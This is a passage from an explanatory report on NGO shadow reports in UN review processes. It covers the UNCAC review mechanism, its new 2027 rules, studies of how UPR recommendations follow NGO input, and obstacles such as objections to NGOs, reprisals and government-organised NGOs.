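The rules let each government decide how open its review will be, so the coalition asks governments to commit to openness voluntarily. A government that signs the coalition's Transparency Pledge promises to publish the focal point's name, an up-to-date schedule, the checklist and the full report. It also promises to involve NGOs throughout the review, brief them on the results and support their attendance as observers at the convention's smaller meetings. Other governments have kept NGOs out of those meetings.

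By November 2025, 42 of the convention's 192 parties had signed the UNCAC Review Transparency Pledge. The UNCAC Coalition's later overview, *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews*, adds Brazil, Costa Rica, Morocco and Ukraine, which signed around the time of the parties' conference that December. The Dominican Republic signed in September 2026, according to the Coalition's *Dominican Republic Signs The UNCAC Review Transparency Pledge*, bringing the total to at least 47.

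Not every government that signed has fully complied. In December 2025 the UNCAC Coalition rated four as fully compliant: Chile, North Macedonia, Switzerland and, perhaps unexpectedly, the United States, which had refused to take part in its UPR a month earlier. It rated another 19 as mostly compliant. Some of the rest weren't yet far enough into their reviews to have anything to publish. Tunisia, however, had ignored repeated requests for information, and the government that signed for Afghanistan in 2021 is no longer in power.

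The coalition says that NGOs have become more involved and governments have released more information since it began monitoring compliance, but it is hard to know how much the pledge contributed. Governments that sign were probably more open to begin with, and the ratings depend partly on what they report about themselves. Bulgaria, for instance, had not answered the coalition's emails. Its rating rose after it published its full report and supplied information about a separate meeting between NGOs and the reviewers. Still, the pledge gives local groups something definite to hold their government to. Moldova has written compliance with it into its national action plan under the Open Government Partnership, an international programme in which governments draw up reform commitments with NGOs.

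### Asking for the documents

If a government won't publish documents, an NGO can try a freedom of information request. The coalition has run a campaign of such requests since 2023. In countries without a freedom of information law, the requests rely on the convention's articles on transparency and participation. Authorities replied in 31 of the 46 countries, but only five released everything they held. The campaign has made 27 more documents public.

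In October 2021, Access Info Europe, an NGO that promotes the right to information, asked Spain's foreign ministry for the self-assessment checklists from both cycles. The ministry gave partial access to material from the first cycle but refused to release the second checklist, citing the review's confidentiality rules and an exception in Spanish law for secrecy required in decision-making. Access Info Europe's *Spanish court orders government to release anti-corruption review documents* (2025) gives the applicant's account of the case.

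Access Info complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the Spanish body that hears such disputes, and won in June 2022. The council found that the review's terms did not require the requested documents to be kept confidential, and thought that the terms, if anything, encouraged openness.

The ministry went to court and at first won. In *Sentencia nº 84/2023* (2023), a judge of the Juzgado Central Contencioso-Administrativo nº 9, a lower administrative court in Madrid, accepted that the checklist was confidential while Ireland and Chile were still examining it. The judge thought it would make no sense to bind the reviewing states to secrecy if the state under review could release the same information. On this view, the review's own rules on access displaced Spain's transparency law. Spain remained free to publish the final report.

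In March 2025 the National Court sided with the council. It held that confidentiality does not cover information that a state produces before the review begins, including the self-assessment checklist. It also found a clear public interest in releasing the checklist, because the convention encourages people outside government to take part in fighting corruption.

The National Court's reading fits the text better. The confidentiality clause binds "the reviewing States parties and the secretariat" and doesn't mention the state under review. The terms also ask that state to consult widely while it prepares the checklist, which is hard to do if the checklist is secret. The lower court's concern about the reviewers' comments was reasonable, since it is harder to write candid drafts if they may appear in a newspaper. But the National Court's argument about timing doesn't apply to those drafts,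 because the reviewers write them after the review has begun.

The judgment is binding only in Spain, but NGOs elsewhere can cite its reasoning when a ministry claims that the UN requires secrecy. By December 2025, despite the judgment, the Spanish ministry still hadn't handed over the checklist that Access Info had requested more than four years earlier. Chile, one of the two countries reviewing Spain, had by then published its own checklist.

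### Researching and delivering a parallel report

The coalition has supported more than 50 parallel reports in the current cycle. By November 2025, four were in progress and local groups had published 49, including 16 in sub-Saharan Africa, 13 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and eight in Europe. Most cover countries that receive development aid, because donors rarely pay for such work in richer countries.

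People writing a parallel report go through the relevant law, then try to find out what happens in practice. They interview officials and people outside government, and file information requests for unpublished statistics and other government records. They note what works and what doesn't, and end with recommendations. The reports also assess how open the country's review has been, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Civil Society Parallel Reports & Follow-up Activities*.

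Interviews and information requests both have side benefits. An official who gives an interview learns that the group exists, and the UNCAC Coalition finds that these contacts have in many cases led governments to involve NGOs more. An unanswered information request is also evidence, because the convention covers public access to information. If a ministry can't or won't say how many corruption cases it has passed to prosecutors, the report can record that and the date of the request.

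When a report comes out, the coalition sends its main findings to the focal point and to the country's diplomats at the UN. It also sends them directly to the two reviewing states, so the government under review can't stop the reviewers from receiving the evidence. The reviewers may well not use it, though, since the guidelines point them to the facts that the government provides.

But reviewers are entitled to put further questions to the government, and an NGO's report can suggest what to ask. If it reports that the anti-corruption agency has had no director for two years, an expert in the reviewing state can ask the government when the agency last had one, then rely on the answer without having to cite the NGO. It therefore helps to end each finding with a question that a reviewer could copy into an email. It also helps to send the report early. Under the draft guidelines, the experts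 send their first written questions within two weeks of an introductory call, and the exchange that follows is meant to last three months. A report that arrives after the visit is less useful, although the group can still ask the focal point to let it comment on the draft review report.

### New rules from 2027

In December 2025 the parties met again in Doha and agreed how the next phase of reviews will work. The UNCAC Coalition (2026) writes that a first-ever vote had seemed likely, but the parties adopted every resolution by consensus. That probably helps to explain why states are mostly "encouraged" or "invited" to act in Resolution 11/2, the one on reviews.

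The UNCAC Coalition's analysis, *Resolution 11/2*, welcomes several changes in the resolution. The most important for parallel reports is that it encourages governments to let reviewers consider information from outsiders when preparing the country report. Governments may also include that information in an annex. The 2009 terms had no comparable provision. A reviewer who wants to use an NGO's findings can now at least cite the resolution.

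| | Reviews under the 2009 terms | Reviews from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside information in the country report | No provision | Government encouraged to allow it and invited to annex it |
| Record of who took part | No provision | Annex to the report covers the outsiders whom the government invited |
| Dates of visits | No duty to publish | Government invited to post them; secretariat compiles a calendar |
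| Self-assessment checklist | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| Full report | Confidential unless the government publishes it | Government encouraged to publish all or part |
| Progress after the review | Government reports in the next phase | Government also asked to report before each conference, voluntarily |

The calendar may be the most useful of these. Groups have often learned of a visit too late to prepare for it, and a calendar that the secretariat updates for each meeting of its oversight group would give them months of notice. It will have gaps where governments choose not to supply their dates.

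The new reviews will also cover more ground than envisaged in the 2009 terms. Governments will report on what they did about earlier recommendations and on other measures taken since, including how these work in practice. This gives NGOs more openings, because parallel reports are best at showing what happens in practice. But the resolution refers to results that governments "decide to share", and to other measures "as provided by the State Party under review". The coalition wanted reviewers to be able to raise new developments themselves, but did not achieve this. It also failed to get NGOs admitted as observers to the oversight group or given a role in following up recommendations. According to the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre's *Including civil society perspectives in UNCAC*, at least seven other anti-corruption treaties support NGOs' participation and transparency in various ways.

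The resolution left the working documents for later: a shorter checklist, a realistic model schedule and a template for country reports. States adopted the documents for the new phase by consensus at a special session in Vienna on 6 November 2026, according to Huter's report for the coalition, *Coalition Welcomes The Adoption Of The Documents For The Next Phase* (2026).

The second draft of the checklist, which states discussed that May, shows how the resolution's language might be applied. It asked the government to list any outsiders it had consulted and to say whether it would publish its answers. It also had an annex for information from NGOs and others, "should the State Party under review wish to include" any. Canada wanted a government that had consulted nobody to explain why and to say whether it would consult anyone later in the review, and the UNCAC Coalition supported the idea.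 Such a question doesn't force a government to consult, but leaving it blank would be slightly embarrassing. Groups should check the adopted wording before quoting any of this to a focal point.

States are due to draw lots for the new phase in May 2027, and the first reviews should begin in July, so groups in the countries reviewed first will have only weeks to prepare. The new phase opens with criminal law and international cooperation, but most existing parallel reports, the 50 or so from the current cycle, cover prevention and asset recovery, which the parties won't reach again until about 2032. A Canadian official who helped to negotiate the original review told NGOs in 2026 to start planning and to contact their governments as soon as possible. A government can still turn groups away, so it makes sense for them to ask while it is deciding how to run the review and whom to invite.

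## Judging whether a report changed anything

A shadow report can help the people it describes only if a point in it passes four stages: it reaches the official documents, a reviewing state raises it, the government under review accepts it, and that government acts on it. In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), an NGO can follow a point through the first three stages in public records. But it can't tell from those records whether the same thing would have happened without the report, and most researchers who have studied the question haven't been able to determine this either.

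### From the report to a recommendation

An NGO can check the first stage by searching the stakeholder summary for its own name. Although the summaries are short, most recommendations seem to appear in them in some form. McMahon (2013), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, spot-checked summaries against the original reports and found only a modest number of NGO recommendations missing.

Researchers have paid more attention to the second stage, comparing what NGOs asked for with what governments then recommended. Moss (2010) made this comparison in *Opportunities for Nongovernmental Organization Advocacy in the Universal Peer Review Process at the UN Human Rights Council*, for the 16 countries reviewed in the UPR's second session, in 2008. The stakeholder summaries for those countries contained 745 NGO concerns, counting observations and factual statements as well as recommendations. According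 to McMahon's summary of the results, 70 per cent of the concerns corresponded to a state's recommendation.

McMahon's own comparison is larger and covers reviews from December 2008 to May 2012. McMahon counted an NGO statement in a summary as a recommendation if it contained a verb such as "urge", "propose" or "should", which gave 6,967 recommendations. For 2,448 of these, McMahon searched UPR Info's database for state recommendations on the same issue and found a close match for 27 per cent and a general match for 40 per cent, or 67 per cent in total.

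General and close matches are very different. Amnesty International wanted Bahrain to allow demonstrations for election purposes, and Japan recommended that Bahrain guarantee freedom of expression, association and peaceful assembly. McMahon coded this as a general match. Human Rights Watch wanted Kazakhstan to cap the sums that courts award for defamation, and the Netherlands recommended that it revise its criminal libel law to limit those awards. This counted as a close match. Bahrain could have accepted Japan's recommendation, pointed to a clause in its constitution, and gone on banning election rallies. Kazakhstan would have found it harder to claim that it had limited awards if its courts were still making huge ones.

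Beckstrand (2015), in *Recommendations, Rhetoric, and Reporting*, examined which NGO requests match state recommendations, using about 3,500 statements from the first cycle's stakeholder summaries. Requests from organisations with UN accreditation matched better than those from other groups. It made no clear difference whether an organisation was domestic or international, or whether it wrote that a government "must" do something or merely asked. Matches also became more common as the cycle went on. Beckstrand attributes this to states getting used to the process and its documents. A simpler explanation is that the average country received 27 recommendations in the first session and 143 in the last, so an NGO's request had many more to match.

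### Why a match doesn't prove influence

The large number of recommendations makes matches hard to interpret in all these studies. In a foreword to Lane's *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (2026), Gianni Magazzeni, who headed the UN office's UPR work until 2023, puts the average at 280 per country, from about 105 states. With that many, some state is bound to mention prisons, violence against women and press freedom. To judge whether McMahon's 67 per cent is high, one would need to know how often an NGO's requests about one country match the recommendations made to a different country in the same region, and McMahon doesn't give that baseline. If it were 55 per cent, most of McMahon's matches would be of a kind that occurs regardless of what the NGO requested.

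States and NGOs may also be reacting to the same facts. If a country's police beat suspects, NGOs will report it, but a UN committee may already have criticised it, and embassies will have read about it in the newspapers. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (Cox, 2019) compared recommendations with countries' scores in an independent human rights dataset. Governments with worse records on civil and political rights generally received more recommendations that called for action, even after Cox controlled for region and country size. So reviewing states have a fair idea of where the problems are, though some of that knowledge may come from NGOs. They would often raise the same subjects as the NGOs even if no diplomat had read the stakeholder summary.

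The studies also start from the summaries, so they leave out any point the UN office cut. If the office cut a fifth of NGO recommendations and states raised none of those, McMahon's figure would fall from 67 per cent to 54 per cent of what NGOs originally asked for.

Other errors lead researchers to underestimate NGOs' influence. An NGO may persuade an embassy directly to raise a point that never appeared in the summary, and a study based on summaries would miss that success. McMahon adds that states edit recommendations for many reasons, including to avoid looking as if they are repeating an NGO. A researcher who looked only for identical wording would therefore miss a good deal of influence.

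A case study of Australia, which also drew on interviews, compared the possible sources of states' recommendations. NGOs' proposals, particularly those of a coalition of domestic groups, corresponded closely to many of the recommendations Australia received, but UN sources had more influence. The comparison may understate the NGOs' influence, because UN committees get much of their information from NGOs. If an NGO convinces a committee, the committee's finding goes into the UN compilation, and a diplomat who takes it from there will credit the UN. *Advancing, Retreating or Stepping on Each Other's Toes*, which also uses Australia as a case, concludes that the expert committees give NGOs more opportunities to influence recommendations than the UPR does. An NGO with limited time may therefore have more influence on the UPR if it sends its evidence to a committee first.

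An NGO can get somewhat better evidence about its own report. If a diplomat mentions the four cities the report named, or recommends an unusual remedy it proposed, coincidence becomes less likely. The NGO should also check UPR Info's database to see whether that state makes the same recommendation to everyone. It can also compare the points it took to embassies with similar points it made only in the report. If states raised six of the ten it lobbied for and five of the ten it didn't, the lobbying probably did little, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

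### Do governments turn down what NGOs ask for?

In Moss's 16 reviews, governments accepted 38 per cent of the recommendations that matched an NGO concern and 57 per cent of those that didn't. This could be because NGOs ask for changes that are harder to make, or because an NGO's support makes a recommendation less welcome. I think the rest of the evidence mostly favours the first explanation.

Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, sorted more than 41,000 recommendations from the UPR's first 20 sessions by how much they demanded. Governments accepted 96 per cent of the mildest, which offer praise or ask for very little, such as sharing best practices. They accepted 84 per cent of general requests and 56 per cent of requests to change their behaviour. In a hypothetical set of recommendations, 70 per cent of those matching NGO concerns ask for a change in behaviour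 and the rest make general requests, while all other recommendations are split evenly among the three levels. At the same acceptance rates, governments would accept 64 per cent of the matching recommendations and 79 per cent of the others, even if they ignored what NGOs wanted.

McMahon found that governments were no less likely to accept a recommendation if it matched an NGO request. They accepted 80 per cent of matching recommendations, compared with 74 per cent of all recommendations. The difference is probably due to double counting. Several states sometimes made the same recommendation and got different answers, so McMahon's figures for acceptance, rejection and unclear answers add up to 106 per cent. Scaled back to 100, acceptance is about 75 per cent. The matching recommendations were also about as demanding as the rest, which fits the idea that governments respond to how demanding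 a recommendation is. McMahon left out the first two sessions, including the one that Moss studied, because states were still learning how the process worked.

Acceptance rates also vary by subject. Governments accepted 94 per cent of recommendations that matched NGO requests on disability and 66 per cent of those on freedom of expression. A press freedom group with a lower acceptance rate than a disability group isn't necessarily worse at advocacy.

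Beckstrand's results are less encouraging for NGOs. Governments covered by more NGO reports were slightly more likely to reject a recommendation, even after Beckstrand allowed for the recommendation's difficulty, subject, region and the country's human rights record. Each additional report was associated with 0.3 per cent higher odds of rejection. For a country with 60 reports instead of five, that would raise a 15 per cent chance of rejection to about 17 per cent. Each step up a five-point scale of difficulty was associated with about 72 per cent higher odds of rejection.

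This could be a backlash against outside pressure, as Beckstrand suggests. NGOs may also write more about governments that were going to resist anyway, which a general human rights score would only partly capture. A few countries may also be distorting the result. The average country had about 17 reports, but Cuba had 326 and Venezuela 579, many of them from village and neighbourhood associations. Beckstrand leaves both countries out of the graphs but apparently not out of the regressions.

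An NGO that judged itself by how many recommendations a government accepted would be tempted to ask for less. According to UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect*, Botswana received 33 recommendations on the death penalty over two cycles and accepted two, both from Uruguay. One was to hold a public debate, and the other was to tell families the date of an execution in advance. A Botswanan human rights organisation later reported that the government had done nothing about the debate.

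### Choosing a state to carry the point

A government's response also depends on which government makes the recommendation. Terman and Voeten measured how close two governments were by how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly, and found that states made milder recommendations to governments they were close to. They cite Tunisia's 2008 review, in which more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated the country on its human rights performance. France, the former colonial power and a donor, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression.

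When a friendly state made a recommendation, though, the government was more likely to accept it. If the two states' voting was one standard deviation closer, the chance of acceptance was six percentage points higher, or eight for the most demanding recommendations. Recommendations from a country's arms suppliers were about five points more likely to be accepted, while the results for aid donors and formal allies were less consistent. These figures compare recommendations on similar subjects that make similar demands. Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, but has to treat a friend's as a sign that the relationship could suffer.

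Another possible explanation is that friendly states pick requests they know the government can accept, or clear the wording with it beforehand. Terman and Voeten's controls (eight groups of subjects and three levels of demand) are too broad to rule this out. If so, an NGO that persuaded a friendly state to make a harder request would get less than the full benefit.

Even at face value, the higher acceptance rate for friendlier states justifies only limited effort. Suppose an NGO's demanding request has a 56 per cent chance of being accepted if a distant state raises it and a 64 per cent chance if a friendlier state does. If the distant state is 50 per cent likely to raise it, the chance that it is both raised and accepted is 28 per cent. The friendlier state would have to be at least 44 per cent likely to raise it to do as well, and friendlier states tend to hold back. Since any number of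 states can make the same recommendation, the NGO should usually ask both.

Governments do sometimes make demanding recommendations to their friends. Terman and Voeten count 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind from military allies and 339 from arms suppliers. Terman told UChicago News that leaders typically criticise friends only when they care strongly about the norm in question, but condemn rivals regardless. An NGO should therefore look for a government that is friendly with the one under review and whose ministers or voters already care about the NGO's subject. For example, a government that has just passed its own law against domestic violence may be willing to raise the subject with an ally.

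### From acceptance to action

About halfway through the first cycle, governments had at least partly carried out 55 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of those they had only noted, according to UPR Info. Terman and Voeten, citing UPR Info's research from 2014, give 48 per cent for accepted recommendations. Governments readily accept recommendations to do things they were already planning, so the higher rate for accepted recommendations doesn't show that accepting one makes a government act on it.

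Combining the rates for each stage gives a rough estimate of how many NGO requests governments eventually carry out. The table starts with 100 requests in the stakeholder summaries, uses McMahon's match rates, and assumes that governments accept 75 per cent of matching recommendations and carry out 55 per cent of the ones they accept.

| | Any match | Close match only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NGO requests in the summaries | 100 | 100 |
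| A state makes a matching recommendation | 67 | 27 |
| The government accepts it | 50 | 20 |
| The government at least partly carries it out by mid-term | 28 | 11 |

The last figure in the right-hand column is probably too high, because close matches tend to be more specific and governments accept demanding recommendations less often. The table also doesn't show how many of the 28 or 11 would have happened without any NGO.

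UPR Info, which promotes the UPR, concedes that the impact of recommendations is hard to isolate because other human rights bodies often make the same ones. It still lists several reforms as direct results of the process. Canada recommended in 2008 that South Korea make marital rape a crime, Slovakia raised the subject again in 2012, and South Korea criminalized it in 2013. The sequence suggests that the recommendations may have helped, but it doesn't show what courts, legislators and women's groups in South Korea contributed. The evidence from Tajikistan is weaker. Switzerland asked the country in 2011 to protect freedom of expression, and UPR Info counts the media law it adopted in 2013 as an improvement, without saying whether journalists became any freer.

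To find out what the review itself changes, we need to compare similar governments, some under review and some not. In 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots to decide the order of reviews, so the year of a country's review is largely a matter of chance. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt, 2025) uses this to compare years with and without a review from 2008 to 2020.

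In a review year, the chance that a government would begin prosecuting its own officials for human rights abuses rose from 13.5 to 18.2 per cent. The chance of an amnesty for political opponents rose from 2.4 to 4.4 per cent. But governments created truth commissions, which investigate past abuses, in only one review year, compared with 1.6 per cent of other years. Schmidt found no change in torture, political killings or general respect for human rights. Schmidt's explanation is that governments under scrutiny take quick, visible steps and avoid anything that might turn up new evidence against them.

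The lottery didn't set every state's review year. Council membership determined it for 56 states, and the results for prosecutions and truth commissions become less certain when Schmidt's simulated lotteries keep those states' dates fixed. The effects also appear only in the review year. Still, this is much better evidence than a list of reforms that followed recommendations. It suggests that an NGO should press for a prosecution or a prisoner's release during the review, but shouldn't expect a truth commission then.

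Schmidt's design, however, measures the effect of the whole review and can't separate the NGO reports from the publicity and diplomacy. At Israel's rescheduled review in October 2013, its delegation announced that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Several NGO reports had raised the treatment of Palestinian prisoners, and Schmidt treats the announcement as the most direct evidence of the review's effect. But the United States had helped to broker an earlier release, and the delegation presented this one as a step towards a peace agreement. The NGOs could reasonably claim to have added to the pressure, but not to have caused the release.

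### Corruption reviews

An NGO can follow much less of this in a corruption convention review, which has no stakeholder summary and leaves no public record of the points that reviewers dropped. Researchers could compare parallel reports with the official reports in countries that have published them in full, but those governments are probably more open than the rest.

Trivunovic, Johnsøn and colleagues (2013), in *The role of civil society in the UNCAC review process*, studied the early reviews of Bangladesh, Brazil, Croatia and Zambia for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre. People generally saw the review as a one-off technical exercise with no clear connection to the fight against corruption. Trivunovic and colleagues attributed this largely to civil society respondents' experience of a process that lacked transparency and gave them no meaningful way to take part. They recommended raising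 awareness of the review and allowing enough time for public participation.

These perceptions come from four countries early in the first round of reviews, and they don't show whether a parallel report changed a recommendation, let alone reduced corruption. The UNCAC Coalition reports closer contact with officials, which is a real gain in access to the review but is not evidence of influence on its findings. Until there is better evidence, a group in this process can at least record when it sent its report, whether the reviewers replied, and whether the published text contains any fact found only in that report.

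### Do reports make lenient reviewers stricter?

Much of the case for shadow reports depends on the idea that they make it harder for governments to go easy on their friends. None of the studies described here tests this idea. Terman and Voeten measure leniency but have no data on NGO reports. Beckstrand counts the reports but examines whether requests matched recommendations and how governments responded to recommendations, not whether friendly states became tougher. Beckstrand finds that countries with more NGO reports received somewhat more recommendations, but the correlation is weak and the additional recommendations could all have come from rivals.

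Researchers could start by combining data on recommendations with data on stakeholder summaries. On Terman and Voeten's three-point severity scale, a state's recommendations are 0.13 points milder for each standard deviation closer it is to the government under review. If shadow reports work as hoped, that difference should be smaller on subjects prominent in the stakeholder summary. But NGOs write most about the worst abuses, and friendly states may treat those differently whether or not anyone has reported them.

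A lottery for places at UPR Info's pre-session briefings would give a clearer answer. If UPR Info chose at random among equally suitable applicants, researchers could check whether friendly states made tougher recommendations on the winning groups' subjects. Collecting enough cases would take several sessions, and some groups with urgent evidence would lose their place by chance. UPR Info could reduce that risk by reserving places for the most urgent cases and holding the lottery only for the remaining places.

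## How reports are blocked, imitated or slanted

Anyone who counts how many of an NGO's requests become recommendations is assuming that the NGO could submit a report, that no government influenced what it wrote, and that it covered the most serious problems. Often at least one of these assumptions is false. Governments keep some groups out and punish others, and a few governments seem to have filled the record with praise from their own organisations. Even independent NGOs mostly write about problems they have access to and can get funding to cover.

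### Meetings closed to NGOs

The Implementation Review Group, which oversees the corruption convention reviews, usually meets three times a year, and NGOs can't attend even as observers. The convention's rules of procedure would let them in, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM*, but the parties haven't applied those rules. NGOs can therefore formally address governments about the convention only at the plenary of the full conference, held every two years.

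Outsiders can't easily find out which governments want the group closed to them. In recent years the parties have been unable to agree on what reports of these meetings should contain, so UNODC has issued none on matters of substance, and by custom it doesn't attribute statements to named countries. The UNCAC Coalition therefore took its own notes at the December 2025 plenary and published them as *UNCAC CoSP11 Plenary Discussion* (2026). Canada, Finland, the United States and the EU asked for more participation by outsiders. Russia and 15 other states, including China, Cuba and Pakistan, insisted that the reviews remain strictly between governments. The parties normally decide by consensus, so a minority of that size can prevent a change.

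More than 500 NGOs, experts and other bodies signed an open letter asking for a more inclusive process, but the December 2025 resolution left the oversight group closed. Some NGOs have got into negotiations by joining a government's delegation. Serbia took Pištaljka, a whistleblowing platform run by journalists, into informal talks in Vienna on a resolution to protect whistleblowers, as its editor describes in the UNCAC Coalition's *CoSP Observer*. Chile had civil society representatives in its delegation in 2025. Joining a delegation is much less useful to a group that wants to criticise its government than to one that shares the government's aims.

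### Objections to named groups and the Atlanta vote

Even the plenary isn't open to every NGO. Under Rule 17 of the conference's procedures, any party can object to an NGO's attendance anonymously and without giving a reason. The National Law Review's *Geopolitics and Corruption* (2025) lists 18 objections between 2017 and 2023 and attributes nearly all to Türkiye and Azerbaijan, but its list supports this for only 11 (eight by Türkiye in 2021 and three by Azerbaijan in 2023). Nobody has publicly identified who made the other seven. The list is probably incomplete, since an objection usually becomes known only if the NGO or the coalition publicises it.

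Türkiye accused the eight groups it objected to in 2021 of links to the movement of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, which it regards as a terrorist organisation. One, the American NGO Integrity Initiatives International, replied that it had published nothing in praise of Gülen, though it had criticised Türkiye's government for undermining the courts. Another, Transparency International Georgia, had defended a teacher whom Türkiye wanted extradited. A third, Access Info Europe, had asked Spain for its self-assessment checklists that October. None of the eight got a chance to answer the accusation before the conference, according to U4's *5 ways to improve CSO engagement in UNCAC* (2022). An NGO can therefore lose access for annoying a government that has no part in reviewing its country.

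Between them, Türkiye and Azerbaijan objected to seven organisations attending the next conference, held in Atlanta in December 2023. Türkiye dropped two objections in the weeks beforehand and two more on the opening morning. Azerbaijan kept its objections to three Armenian groups: Transparency International's Armenian chapter, the Freedom of Information Center of Armenia and the Armavir Development Center. The parties then voted 61 to 3 to admit every NGO that had asked to attend, the first vote of this kind in the convention's history.

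The result showed that a government can call a vote on an objection and win, but it was weak evidence of support for NGOs because about two-thirds of the parties abstained or took no part. Publicity may also have helped. As the conference opened, the coalition and Transparency International condemned the objections and asked for a fairer procedure in a joint statement, published as the UNCAC Coalition's *UNCAC CoSP10* (2023), though Türkiye had already given way by then.

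The parties kept the objection procedure, and governments used it against several groups again before the 2025 conference in Doha. No objection was still standing when the conference opened, but one had lapsed only because the organisation withdrew its registration, according to a joint NGO statement published by the UNCAC Coalition. A count of objections on the opening day would have missed that group. Objections settled late also do harm, because the NGO has to arrange visas and flights without knowing whether it will get in. The Armavir Development Center signed the Doha statement.

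The UPR has no equivalent of Rule 17 for written reports, but governments can still obstruct the UN accreditation that NGOs need to speak in the plenary. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, complains in its statement *42nd Session of the UN Human Rights Council* that states on the UN's Economic and Social Council tried to block accreditation for human rights organisations.

### Officials in the room

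In a corruption convention review, a government can admit NGOs and still keep them from speaking freely, because its officials don't have to leave the room. U4's *Future-proofing UNCAC reviews through transparency and civil society* (2025) reports that officials are often present. Of the NGOs U4 surveyed, 70 per cent named the lack of government consultation as the biggest weakness of the self-assessment stage, and 42 per cent thought the process in their country had been inclusive.

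The official statistics don't show how common the problem is. UNODC reports that 95 per cent of country visits involve people from outside government, but it doesn't publish how many NGOs attended, which ones, or in what format. A visit that included a two-hour private meeting with 30 NGOs counts the same as one where a minister's staff attended alongside a chamber of commerce.

Once country reports carry the new annex on invited outsiders, an observer could compare it with the groups known to work on corruption in the country, starting with any that wrote a parallel report. If the author of the only parallel report wasn't invited, the focal point should be able to explain why. The annex may not record who else was present, so the observer would also have to ask those who attended.

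Reviewers can partly address the problem by meeting NGOs privately before the visit begins, as they have done in more than a dozen countries. But the government usually still knows who attended. The UNCAC Coalition lists Burundi as an example of good practice on private meetings, but Burundi is also among the states the UN Secretary-General named in 2026 in connection with reprisals.

### Reprisals

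The UN Secretary-General reports every year on people who are intimidated or punished for cooperating with the UN. The latest report covers May 2025 to April 2026 and describes cases involving 32 states. It leaves out verified claims involving four more states because publication might endanger the victims, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression* (2026).

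Eight of the 32 states sit on the Human Rights Council: Burundi, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, France, India, Pakistan and Viet Nam. They make up 17 per cent of the Council's 47 members, and the 32 make up the same share of all UN member states. By this measure, the governments that run the UPR treat people who contribute to UN human rights work no better than other governments do.

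Leaving the country doesn't always protect people from reprisals. At least 43 people and four organisations faced reprisals outside their countries of origin, in cases linked to 15 of the states. These included detention, physical attacks, surveillance and confiscated passports, and some governments intimidated relatives who had stayed behind. More than half of the states had also applied, passed or amended laws that restrict civil society, according to Global Issues' *UN report warns of reprisals against those who collaborate* (2026).

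One case from the Secretary-General's earlier reports directly involves shadow reports. In 2022 the Algerian League for the Defence of Human Rights helped to prepare two alternative reports, and the UN human rights office cited both in its stakeholder summary for Algeria's UPR. The interior ministry had petitioned a court that May to dissolve the league, and the court did so in September without notifying the league. Members found out through social media in December, according to the MENA Rights Group (2025), an NGO that works on the Middle East and North Africa. Two of the members, Jamila Loukil and Kaddour Chouicha, had planned to travel to Geneva for the review. They were also prosecuted over their human rights work, and a court acquitted them in December 2023.

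The timing doesn't prove that the ministry acted because of the reports, since the league did a lot of other work that a government might dislike. But dissolving an NGO removes it from later reviews whatever the motive. CIVICUS described earlier cases in Viet Nam, China, Kazakhstan and Malaysia as direct results of taking part in the UPR.

The number of known cases is a poor measure of how often reprisals happen. Many victims keep quiet for fear of making things worse, and in the 2025 report more than 40 individuals and 14 organisations asked the UN not to name them. Rates from other parts of the UN system are more informative. The United Nations (2025) describes a survey of 55 women who briefed the Security Council in 2024 on behalf of civil society. Of the 25 who replied, seven had concerns about reprisals connected with their briefings. At the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears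 complaints about the bank's projects, 41 per cent of cases included allegations of reprisals and 49 per cent included requests for confidentiality. UPR contributors are a different group, but the UN human rights office has an account for each of them and could send them a similar survey.

A change in who submits reports can also be a sign of fear. If eight domestic groups wrote reports for a country's last review and only one does so now, while exiles and international organisations cover the subject instead, observers should ask why the other seven stopped. They may have run out of money, or they may be afraid. ISHR's *Reprisals*, which summarises 66 cases in 24 countries that ISHR sent to the Secretary-General, notes increasing self-censorship.

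The UN's main response has been to publicise cases. The Secretary-General's 2025 report was the sixteenth in the series. Council presidents also raise allegations with the ambassadors concerned. In October 2024, 80 states and the EU made a joint statement against reprisals. The Secretary-General included the Algerian league in three consecutive reports, from 2023 to 2025, but it was still dissolved in 2026, according to the MENA Rights Group's *Intimidation and reprisals for cooperation with the UN* (2026). One case isn't enough to tell whether publicity deters other governments.

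Practical help is more modest but reaches people more reliably. The UN's fund for torture victims gives emergency grants to organisations that suffer retaliation, and one government has begun temporarily hosting threatened activists. An NGO can also reduce the risk beforehand. Since UPR submissions can't be anonymous, a local group in danger may do better to give its evidence to an international organisation willing to submit it under its own name. The local group then gets no public credit, and reviewers have to trust an intermediary.

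### Praise from government-organised NGOs

Silencing critics attracts attention, so a government can instead add favourable submissions to the record through a government-organised NGO, a group that claims to be independent but was created or is steered by the government. McMahon writes that such groups have in some cases led to more "soft" recommendations in the UPR and more positive responses to them. Anecdotal evidence suggests that they were active in the reviews of China, Venezuela and Cuba.

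The length limit on the stakeholder summary makes this tactic more effective. If the summary were divided evenly among the reports Beckstrand counted, each report on Venezuela would get nine words and each report on Cuba 16. The UN human rights office can leave some reports out, but its staff still have to read them all, and a paragraph saying that many associations praise the health service leaves less space for one about prisons.

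Friendly reports also make it easier for reviewing states to be lenient. A delegation can cite civil society when it praises an ally, and it can point to disagreement among NGOs if someone asks why it didn't mention torture. For this to work, the government under review needs a reviewing state that is willing to use the reports, just as any NGO does.

Nobody knows how common the practice is. In 2013 McMahon knew of no credible database that identified these organisations, and people disagree about how to define them. Government funding doesn't prove that a group isn't independent, because many independent charities run shelters or clinics on public grants. Praise for the government doesn't prove it either, since a neighbourhood association in Havana may sincerely think that its clinic is good, and may be right. The number of submissions is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof.

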